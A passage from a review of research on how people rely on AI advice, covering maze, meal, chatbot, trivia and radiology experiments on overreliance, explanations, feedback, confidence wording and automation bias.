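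Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on acceptance of wrong answers |
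|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of small ones, with no explanation | More acceptance |
| Highlighted route instead of no explanation | Less acceptance in the largest mazes, no clear difference in small or medium ones |
| Written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a highlighted route | More acceptance, about as much as with no explanation |
| A different colour for the route after it crossed a wall | No acceptance among 15 participants |
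| 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze | Less acceptance |

In the remaining study, participants gave up more pay for explanations that saved them more work. One prediction of the account, that highlighting would also help in medium mazes, was wrong.

The effect of pay is particularly good evidence for the account because the same people solved mazes of the same size at both rates, and only the reward for getting them right changed. Accepting more wrong answers in a large maze does not prove that people chose not to check, since some may check and make a mistake.

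The account may also explain why, in some earlier experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that those tasks were too easy to make an explanation worth reading, or that the explanations took too much effort to follow. In their mazes, people could check the answer by glancing at the route. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows a radiologist where the software responded, but she still has to work out whether the patch is a nodule. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used unusually good explanations and a low-stakes game, so it is unclear how much easier a typical explanation would make checking in professional work.

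### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also make it harder to rely on an AI without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to do this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. In one, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their decision. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click a button to see it.

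The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, but missed the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestions picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people who worked without any AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same meals, so wrong advice still made people much less accurate under the forcing designs.

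Across all the meals, the forcing designs did not improve performance. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing designs also make people accept less of an AI's correct advice, which would explain why the gains disappeared. Results did not differ significantly between the three designs, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a simple delay.

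People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. With the forcing designs, these people made the best replacement for 11% of the meals the AI got wrong, up from 2%. The rise among the others, from 3% to 6%, was not statistically significant.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely think through each suggestion and instead form a general rule about whether to follow the AI. Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion may interrupt that habit, but it doesn't solve the problem Agarwal and colleagues found. A radiologist who has written down her own estimate of 60% still has to work out how far the software's 30% should change it.

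### The pattern across experiments

Researchers have found similarly disappointing results in many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64, where g is the difference in standard deviations), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

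The second comparison sets a high standard, because a person who accepted every answer from a superior AI would only match it. But anyone who did worse than that AI lost some of its advantage. The combination fell well short of the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54), but beat both when people were better alone (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Adding explanations or showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

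The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). For tasks such as writing, the average was positive (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 results and did not differ significantly from zero. The difference matters for the developer because she can edit her chatbot's reply or ask for another, while people in most of these experiments could only choose one of the available options.

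The overall pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor to this meta-analysis, collected 1,955 comparisons of human-AI combinations with people working alone and again found that the combinations did better (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combinations did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). Results varied widely between studies, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular task.

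*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is one of the exceptions. People working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. Those who worked with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did better than they or the model did alone. Working with a language model helped people even on questions the model could not answer by itself. The study attributes this to skill in getting useful information from a model, catching its errors and knowing when to rely on it. In a conversation, people can ask for a reason or a missing fact and then reach a better answer themselves.

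### Doubting a chatbot and accepting its answer

Conversation also gives a chatbot more chances to persuade. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who used a chatbot with planted errors. Participants ranked equipment for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The study measured overreliance by how much the errors affected participants' final answers, then looked for sequences of actions associated with high or low overreliance.

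People who relied less on wrong answers tended to read the task carefully before using the chatbot, and they edited what they pasted. In the ranking task, they read the chatbot's answer once and then worked through the items themselves, while people who relied more went back to the answer for each item. When planning the trip, those who relied more typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute without editing.

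The best support for the fourth view comes from nine people in the ranking task who paused, typed and deleted text, and questioned the chatbot's answer, but generally accepted its errors in the end. One of them asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant discussed the reasons for disagreeing with the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". Liu and colleagues think that such people sensed something might be wrong but did not look for evidence elsewhere.

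These people may have been willing to check. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to stand by its errors and justify them, and each task had a 15-minute limit. Someone who asks a sensible question and gets a plausible answer has made some effort to check, but with an unreliable source. A better mental model might have helped, such as the belief that a chatbot can defend a false statement as fluently as a true one.

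The link between copying and overreliance also comes partly from how overreliance was measured. In the trip-planning task, the score was the share of planted errors left in the finished plan, so people who pasted more of the chatbot's text were likely to score higher. Liu and colleagues propose using these signs to trigger warnings while people work, but acknowledge that they have too little data to build a reliable detector. Time pressure or low motivation could produce the same behaviour.

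### Is this a fault in the mental model after all?

Defenders of mental models can reply that a radiologist who misjudges how much the AI's evidence overlaps with her own has a false belief about the AI. A full mental model of the AI would include which X-rays both she and the AI are likely to get wrong. Agarwal and colleagues do not say whether the radiologists reasoned badly from true beliefs or well from an incorrect mental model of the AI's predictions.

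The radiologists knew that the AI was given only the X-ray, which they were looking at too, so they could have concluded that the two opinions were not independent. They may not have drawn that conclusion, like the people who studied the phaser diagram and still switched accumulators for no reason. But knowing how much two opinions overlap is much more useful than knowing only that they do, and the introduction to the AI did not focus on the amount of overlap.

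Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by showing radiologists many cases in which they and the software had made the same mistake, until the radiologists could predict the software's output from their own reading. If the radiologists then correctly combined the software's opinion with their own, the problem had been their mental model. If they still counted the shared evidence twice, the problem was their reasoning, and software that combined the opinions for them would help more than further training.

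Underweighting is harder to explain by beliefs about the AI, because few of the radiologists thought it was inaccurate. They may have overestimated their own accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis that found radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. Radiologists' beliefs about their own accuracy matter a great deal for reliance, but they aren't part of a mental model of the AI.

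Mental models can matter more under the cost-benefit account than it may seem. In the example with a 50-cent reward, checking any answer gained 10 cents on average because the AI was wrong 20% of the time. Suppose the user learns that all the errors occur in one recognisable quarter of the mazes. The AI is then wrong on about 80% of that quarter, so each check there gains 40 cents on average, and she can accept the other answers without checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the AI's errors across mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants would not notice a pattern. Their studies show that effort matters when people cannot tell where an AI fails, but they don't show that effort matters more than knowing where it fails.

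Many of the experiments behind the wider pattern also gave people little chance to build a good mental model. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each decision. In the typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice.

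When participants got explanations but no feedback, they did worse with the AI than the better of the two, person or AI, did alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.3), but so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or negative. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. However, none of the 74 papers compared people who received feedback with otherwise similar people who did not, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways.

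## Do people learn a system's strengths and weaknesses by using it?

Suppose the developer's chatbot also translates customers' emails and writes product descriptions. On the first view, a few months of watching it should teach her which of these jobs it does badly. She can override it sensibly only if she learns this. In the assembly-line game with Marvin, experience did correct people's beliefs.

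On the third view, we should expect her errors to persist. People expect an AI that does well or badly at one task to do the same at others, so good translations may raise her trust in the chatbot's answers about returns. And if one bad answer makes her stop using it for a job, she won't see any later results that could change her mind.

On both views, people respond to the results they see. The views differ on whether people judge a system separately for each task, and whether they see enough results to correct a false belief.

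### One assistant, three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju followed 240 people as they used the same AI assistant to judge whether sentences were grammatical, plan one-day trips and answer questions about pictures. Each person completed ten trials of each task, and the order of the tasks was random. The researchers had prepared the assistant's answers in advance, and 30% were right for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures.

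On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

The researchers compared these estimates with a benchmark called the Beta-Binomial model, which treats a starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier answers. Someone whose belief is worth seven successes in ten answers starts at 70%. Each new answer then joins the count:

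belief = (7 + new successes) / (10 + new answers)

Three failures in a row lower her estimate to 7/13, or 54%. If her belief were firmer, as if based on 70 successes in 100 answers, the same failures would lower it only to 70/103, or 68%.

To find out how firm each belief was, the researchers asked participants how often they would expect the assistant to be right if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 70% and replies "73%" and "64%" holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen ten answers, seven of them right. One more right answer would make it 8/11, or 73%, and one more wrong answer would make it 7/11, or 64%.

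Participants moved their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark (0.52 of each step). For the person who starts at 70%, the difference looks like this:

| | Benchmark | Half the benchmark rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 70% |
| After one failure | 64% | 67% |
| After two failures | 58% | 64% |
| After three failures | 54% | 62% |

If the user thinks she would be right 60% of the time on her own, she should take over after the assistant's second failure. If she learns at half the benchmark rate, she takes over only after the fifth. After ten grammar trials with three successes, she would estimate the assistant's accuracy at 50% if she learned at the benchmark rate and at 60% if she learned at half that rate, although its true accuracy was 30%.

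The estimate of one half depends on the answers to the hypothetical questions. If participants exaggerated how much a single error would change their opinion of the assistant, the benchmark was too high and the estimate too low. Careless answers could also have lowered the estimate. The strictest analysis excluded hypothetical answers that made no sense, such as expecting to think better of the assistant after an error, which left 3,430 updates. Looser exclusion rules gave almost the same result, between 0.47 and 0.49.

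People's beliefs about the assistant also carried over between tasks. For every 10 points higher that people rated it at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, since the tasks have little in common. That seems too strict, because someone who knows nothing about a new task can reasonably take the assistant's record on other tasks as a hint, although the hint was misleading in this experiment.

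Learning may not explain all of the link, because people who are generally optimistic about AI will give high ratings both times. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the link nearly disappeared (0.4 points for every 10, p = 0.41). But each person supplied only two comparisons, and someone who rates the AI highly at the start of the second task tends to rate it highly at the end too, which biases this check against finding carry-over.

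The researchers estimate that people who had just seen the assistant get 90% right began the next task about 5 points higher than people who had just seen it get 30% right. Because the tasks came in random order, differences in personality can't explain that gap. Carry-over therefore seems real, as the third view predicts, but small.

Participants' beliefs about the assistant also predicted whether they delegated. A belief 10 points higher went with about 20% higher odds of delegating on the next trial. Given the same belief about the assistant, participants who were 10 points more confident in their own ability had about 14% lower odds of delegating.

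### First impressions

First impressions have more influence when people are slow to update their views of a system. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (2021), Nourani and colleagues varied whether people saw a video-recognition system's strengths or its weaknesses first. People who saw its strengths first followed it too readily and made more mistakes. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated what the system could do.

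People can also form an impression of a system before they use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) showed 162 people a web page introducing the language model they were about to use. A third read an accurate description. The others read about a stronger or weaker model from the same company, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. Participants then worked with the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

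Before the three tasks, people who expected a stronger model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8 among those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed after the tasks but did not close. The quality of people's work depended on the model they actually used, not on how it was described, but it did not predict how their opinions of the model changed. Their opinions improved when the model met their expectations and when they felt more confident working with it.

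The session was short and an acronym has no right answer, so participants had little evidence they could use to correct the description. The result applies better to open-ended work than to the developer's chatbot, because she can check its answers about returns against the shop's policy.

### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

By contrast, the older and better-known *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. On this account, people punish an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a human adviser's. Biswas and colleagues describe the loss of trust as larger than Bayesian updating would justify.

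That could be true even if people usually update slowly. The estimate of one half averages over successes and failures, so people could be reacting more strongly to failures than it suggests. Deciding whether to use an algorithm at all is also different from estimating the chance that its next answer is right.

But later experiments have found weaker reactions, and some have found that people prefer algorithms to human judgement, which researchers call algorithm appreciation. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, people bid for the chance to use the diagram tool. Based on its record alone, that chance was worth 45 cents when the tool had made one error in ten and 25 cents when it had made five. Average bids were already well below 45 cents after one error, perhaps because people doubted their own prompts, but they were only 6 cents lower after five.

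Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people adopted a language model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. A record of right answers also helped the language model more than the human. But participants were not told which kind of adviser they had, so the results are better evidence of how persuasively language models argue than of people's attitudes to algorithms.

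### When nobody says whether the answer was right

People learned the right answer after every trial in the Marvin game and the three-task experiment. Chatbot users often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and nobody tells them later. Jones and colleagues tested how much this difference in feedback matters.

Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Depending on the student, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer to a question the student was unsure about. One group of 123 students were told the correct answer after each conversation, and a later group of 128 were not. The table shows how many students adopted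 the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students' reliance on the model started high, and the model's record affected it only when they received feedback. Reliance fell when they saw evidence of errors, but it was still 61% after the model had been wrong four times in a row. That is high, and hard to reconcile with a general aversion to algorithms that err.

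A third experiment, with 420 students, used a harder test and randomly assigned which students got feedback. In the last conversation, the model argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of. Among students who got feedback, 67% gave up the correct answer if the model had always been right before, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

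In the second experiment, students who got no feedback still rated the model that was always right as making fewer errors than the other models (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they relied on it no more. Knowing the subject also gave students some protection against the model's errors. In their first conversation, about a question they had answered confidently, students in the first two experiments who disagreed with the model came to agree with it 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong.

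The model was told to persuade and allowed to invent facts, so it probably defended its errors more skilfully than an ordinary chatbot would. Five conversations is also a small number. But a model that is always wrong should be much easier to recognise than one that is occasionally wrong, yet students without feedback did not treat it any differently.

### Judging an answer by its length and tone

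People who can't check an answer have to judge it by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines how well this works. In the study, 301 people saw questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

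The researchers compared people's confidence in the models' answers with the probabilities the models had assigned to those answers, which users don't normally see. One measure was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The models' probabilities scored between 75% and 78%. The confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% or 60%, so they didn't get most of the information in the probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

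People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but this is weaker evidence about everyday use because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The two models in that part of the study got only 50% and 55% right, so someone who roughly knew a model's usual accuracy would have overestimated it here. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

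In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations' length and wording. Long explanations, typically between 64 and 115 words, made people more confident than short ones of about 24 to 34 words, but did not help them recognise errors. The score for this was 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model's output contained only an answer and a statement of confidence.

Wording also strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest when an explanation began "I am not sure" and highest when it began "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, people's confidence was closer to the model's true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on existing responses, and nobody used a chatbot that adjusted its wording.

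Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model, but it did not make their own answers in the multiple-choice experiments more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model's answers. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

People can also interpret the same words differently when they come from different systems. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a trivia game with two AI agents. Players saw only the phrase each agent used to introduce its answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and not the answer. They gained a point if they relied on an agent that was right, lost one if it was wrong, and got nothing if they chose to look the answer up later. Both agents used the same moderate phrases, such as "I'm pretty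 sure it's", but one mixed them with confident phrases and the other with doubtful ones.

Players relied on the moderate phrases about 5 percentage points less often when they came from the usually confident agent. "Pretty sure" sounds like doubt from a speaker who is normally certain. Yet players thought this agent was more competent, and 74% were willing to work with it again, compared with 40% for the other agent. They based these opinions on the agents' tone, since they had never seen an answer from either one.

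The phrases came in random order, so the experiment tested an agent's usual tone rather than a change of tone over time. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues cite two earlier studies of such changes. In both, people who first met an overconfident system kept misjudging when to rely on it, even after its stated confidence became accurate. If the same holds for chatbots, a company that corrects its product's tone can't expect users to adjust at once.

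### Do experienced users predict current models better?

The best-known experiment on professionals misjudging where AI fails is now dated. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants worked faster and better on tasks within the model's ability. On a task chosen to lie outside it, those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. "Jagged frontier" became a common name for the uneven boundary between what AI does well and badly.

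That boundary has since moved a long way. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has overtaken human experts on many well-specified tasks whose results people can evaluate. It finds that people are still better at long projects, genuinely new problems and judging how confident to be. A consultant who learned in 2023 what GPT-4 could not do, and never checked again, would now turn down much useful help.

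Learning the new boundary may take a long time. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows mathematically that even sophisticated users are slow to learn where a model is reliable when there are many kinds of task, or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. They can infer little from a success on one task if a small difference in the next can lead to failure.

Experienced users behave as if they have learned something about systems' strengths and weaknesses. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 73% said they matched models to the difficulty of a task and 59% to particular capabilities. Only 27% said they usually accepted the default model. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 36 graduate students, 35 of whom used language models.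 The students described a repeating cycle in which a failure led them to check more, change their prompts or stop delegating some task, until another failure made them reconsider.

Neither study tested whether these beliefs were accurate, and even people who know their work well can misjudge how a tool will affect it. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) cites a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on their own long-standing projects. They predicted that AI tools would make them 20% to 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones.

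Other 2026 studies suggest that frequent use is not enough to teach people a system's strengths and weaknesses. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, a misleading description swayed frequent chatbot users as easily as everyone else, although with 54 people in each group the study could have missed a moderate difference. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that how often people used AI did not predict how well they knew when they wanted its help. This is knowledge of oneself rather than of the model, but it might also be expected to improve with practice. In the three-task experiment, people who scored higher on AI literacy started with higher, but not necessarily more accurate, expectations of the assistant.

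People may not keep track of how they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did so when given the task. The study also found that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks. People who don't notice how often they use a chatbot are unlikely to keep a reliable count of its mistakes.

Hours of use may be the wrong measure of experience, because people learn little from answers they never check. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that most users could recall a good experience with generative AI, but most could not recall a bad one. Those who could not may have encountered few errors, or they may have accepted the ones they encountered, as the students without feedback did.

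## What decides whether a radiologist overrides a wrong reading?

In this invented example, software flags a possible nodule on the chest scans of 100 patients. It tends to mistake old scars for nodules, so its flags are much less reliable for the 20 patients with lung scarring.

| | Flags | Right | Wrong | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without scarring | 80 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
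| Patients with scarring | 20 | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| All patients | 100 | 78 | 22 | 78% |

One radiologist knows only that 78% of flags are right, while her colleague also knows that flags are often wrong in patients with scarring. Each has time to look up earlier scans for 20 of the 100 flagged patients, and in this example the comparison always shows whether a flag is right. The first radiologist has no reason to doubt one flag more than another, so she picks 20 patients at random and finds four or five of the 22 wrong flags on average. Her colleague picks the 20 patients with scarring and finds 14.

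The colleague should not reject every flag on a scarred lung, because six of the 20 flagged patients do have a nodule. If a miss is again nine times as bad as a needless scan, rejecting all 20 flags does 54 units of harm and accepting them all does 14, so a follow-up scan is still the better choice under the accept-or-override rule. Knowing where the software fails is mainly useful to her for deciding where to look harder.

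The first view predicts her advantage, but only if she remembers the weakness, notices the scarring and makes the effort to check. Real radiologists can fail at any of these steps.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from a system presented as AI. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

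| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures fit the fourth view's account of automation bias, but the study's design also gave the radiologists a false mental model of the AI. The researchers simulated the AI and made it right ten times in a row, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust its next suggestion. Some of what looks like poor judgement may therefore be a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence.

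The gap between the two columns also overstates how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because right suggestions probably raised it. Comparing both columns with unaided readings of the same mammograms would separate the two effects.

When the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists followed it much further than very experienced ones did (4.0 against 1.2 on the researchers' measure of bias). Both groups saw the same run of right answers, so that run can't easily explain the difference. Someone who knows mammograms well can see that a suggestion is wrong without knowing anything about the AI. None of the four views gives much weight to knowledge of mammograms.

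An AI can also mislead radiologists by failing to flag a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI missed a cancer, the typical reader found 39% of cancers, down from 71%. Readers were less likely to look at the cancer, and looked at it for less time. This supports the fourth view's claim that people save effort when an AI seems to have done the work. It also shows a limit of the scarring example, in which the flag marks where the radiologist should look. When the software flags nothing, she has to decide for herself to search the image.

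### Explanations of wrong advice

An explanation might help a radiologist notice that the AI is wrong. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation on chest X-rays. A local explanation put a box around the part of the image that supposedly supported the diagnosis, while a global explanation showed similar images from earlier cases. In the study, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight cases with a simulated AI (Applied Radiology, *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 2024). They had the patient's clinical history and could accept, modify or reject the AI's advice.

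| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was wrong, physicians reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time with either explanation. The box around one finding helped them accept correct advice and made them decide faster, whether the advice was right or wrong. This favours the fourth view, because the explanation changed how quickly physicians agreed without making them better at spotting errors. It is weaker evidence against the second view, because the box doesn't explain the system.

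Prinster and colleagues also found that explanations affected physicians who were unaware of the effect. Asking these physicians about their reliance on the AI would not have revealed it.

Other experiments have found more benefit from explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who got explanations with the AI's output scored 83.8% on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without lesions, compared with 79.1% for those who got none. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, which suggests that explanations helped radiologists dismiss false alarms rather than find more lesions.

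The form of an explanation seems to matter with language models too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), which found that radiologists did best when a model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors are familiar with that format. The cost-benefit account from the fourth view plausibly explains this, because a radiologist can check each step of an argument against the image, while a list gives her little help in checking any of its answers.

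### Which radiologists benefit

A 2024 analysis examined which radiologists gained from seeing an AI's predictions, using readings by 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment that Agarwal and colleagues ran. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict this, either separately or together. This larger analysis casts doubt on the idea, suggested by the mammography results, that hospitals could protect patients by giving AI only to experienced radiologists.

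With the AI, some radiologists' probability estimates became up to 1.4 percentage points more accurate on average, while others' became up to 1.3 points less accurate. These changes were large enough to matter, because the radiologists' average errors without the AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

Radiologists' accuracy without the AI also poorly predicted who would benefit from it. Earlier claims that weaker radiologists gain most may partly reflect regression to the mean. A radiologist who misreads a case through bad luck will probably do better the next time she reads it, with or without help. If researchers measure her skill and her improvement on the same cases, she looks like a weak reader whom the AI has helped. In the 2024 analysis, low skill was strongly linked to improvement when the researchers measured both on the same cases, but the link disappeared when they used separate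 cases.

The two results on experience are compatible. Dratsch and colleagues measured how radiologists handled wrong advice, while the 2024 analysis measured the average effect of a real system's predictions, most of which were fairly accurate. Experienced radiologists may resist wrong advice but also ignore some good advice, and so gain no more than others overall. The finding about previous use of AI tools suggests that working with AI may not be enough to teach radiologists its error boundary.

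The AI's accuracy predicted its effect on radiologists' estimates. When its prediction was within 20 points of the correct probability, their estimates improved by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their estimates worsened by 17 points. The radiologists evidently struggled to recognise even very large errors. But errors of more than 80 points affected only 371 assessments, compared with about 176,000 in which the AI was within 20 points.

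Experiments with many planted errors show what happens when an AI is wrong, but not how much harm AI does in ordinary use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, finds that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, by contrast, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

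### Second readers who overturn the AI

Some radiologists are quite willing to overrule an AI. Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI does the first reading. Four radiologists did the second reading for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each case, the researchers randomised whether the first reader was an AI or one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader was told which. The second reader saw the first reader's marks as plain boxes and could keep or dismiss them, or add more.

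After the researchers allowed for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first as when a human had. They attribute this mainly to second readers dismissing the AI's false alarms. Although second readers were better at correcting the AI's mistakes, the AI made more of them, so final decisions were correct less often with the AI (80.8%) than with a human first reader (85.0%). The AI correctly cleared only 71.5% of healthy breasts, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers.

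The result seems to contradict Dratsch and colleagues, but the first view could explain the difference. Before they started, the second readers had a 30-minute practice session and read a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common failures. The radiologists in the earlier experiment had instead seen the AI read ten mammograms correctly in a row. However, Sossavi and colleagues gave the summary to every second reader, so their study can't show whether it made the difference.

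The AI's errors may also have been easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large calcium deposits, which are usually harmless, but only 21% of those about benign lumps. Experts who later reviewed the AI's marks found only normal tissue in 23 of them. A radiologist can dismiss such a mark by looking at the image, whatever they believe about AI. A fairer comparison would have second readers judge the same wrong marks, labelled at random as coming from an AI or a person.

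The experiment came close to this by varying whether second readers knew who had read first. They corrected errors in 19.1% of cases when they knew, and in 13.6% when they didn't. The boxes looked the same either way, so the radiologists' beliefs about the source of the boxes probably affected how closely they checked them. Like the players in the trivia study, they don't seem to have treated the AI simply as another person, which is evidence against a strict version of the third view.

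Scepticism can also lead radiologists to miss cancers. In 13 readings, the AI correctly marked a cancer but the second reader dismissed the mark. Most of these cancers were small or subtle, with a median size of 11 millimetres. The second readers got no feedback, so they could not learn from these mistakes.

Radiologists also seem to keep their own opinion if they recorded it first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainees read mammograms without help. Four weeks later, they saw their earlier ratings alongside a commercial AI's output. They changed the BI-RADS category in only 9.7% of 2,230 readings, and agreed somewhat more with experts afterwards. They recognised 82.3% of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, up from 72.0%.

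This result supports the fourth view's advice to decide before seeing the AI's answer. However, every trainee decided first, and no group read the images a second time without the AI. The trainees' confidence changed about twice as often as their ratings did. When only their confidence changed, the usual reason was that they trusted the AI, not that they had noticed something new in the image.

### Right about the finding, wrong about the patient

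A radiologist has to decide both what a finding is and what to do about it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) asked 20 trainee radiologists to make both decisions for 15 invented breast-imaging cases. The trainees read written descriptions instead of viewing images, along with a statement such as "AI estimated malignancy risk: 70%". The researchers deliberately gave each trainee some wrong estimates.

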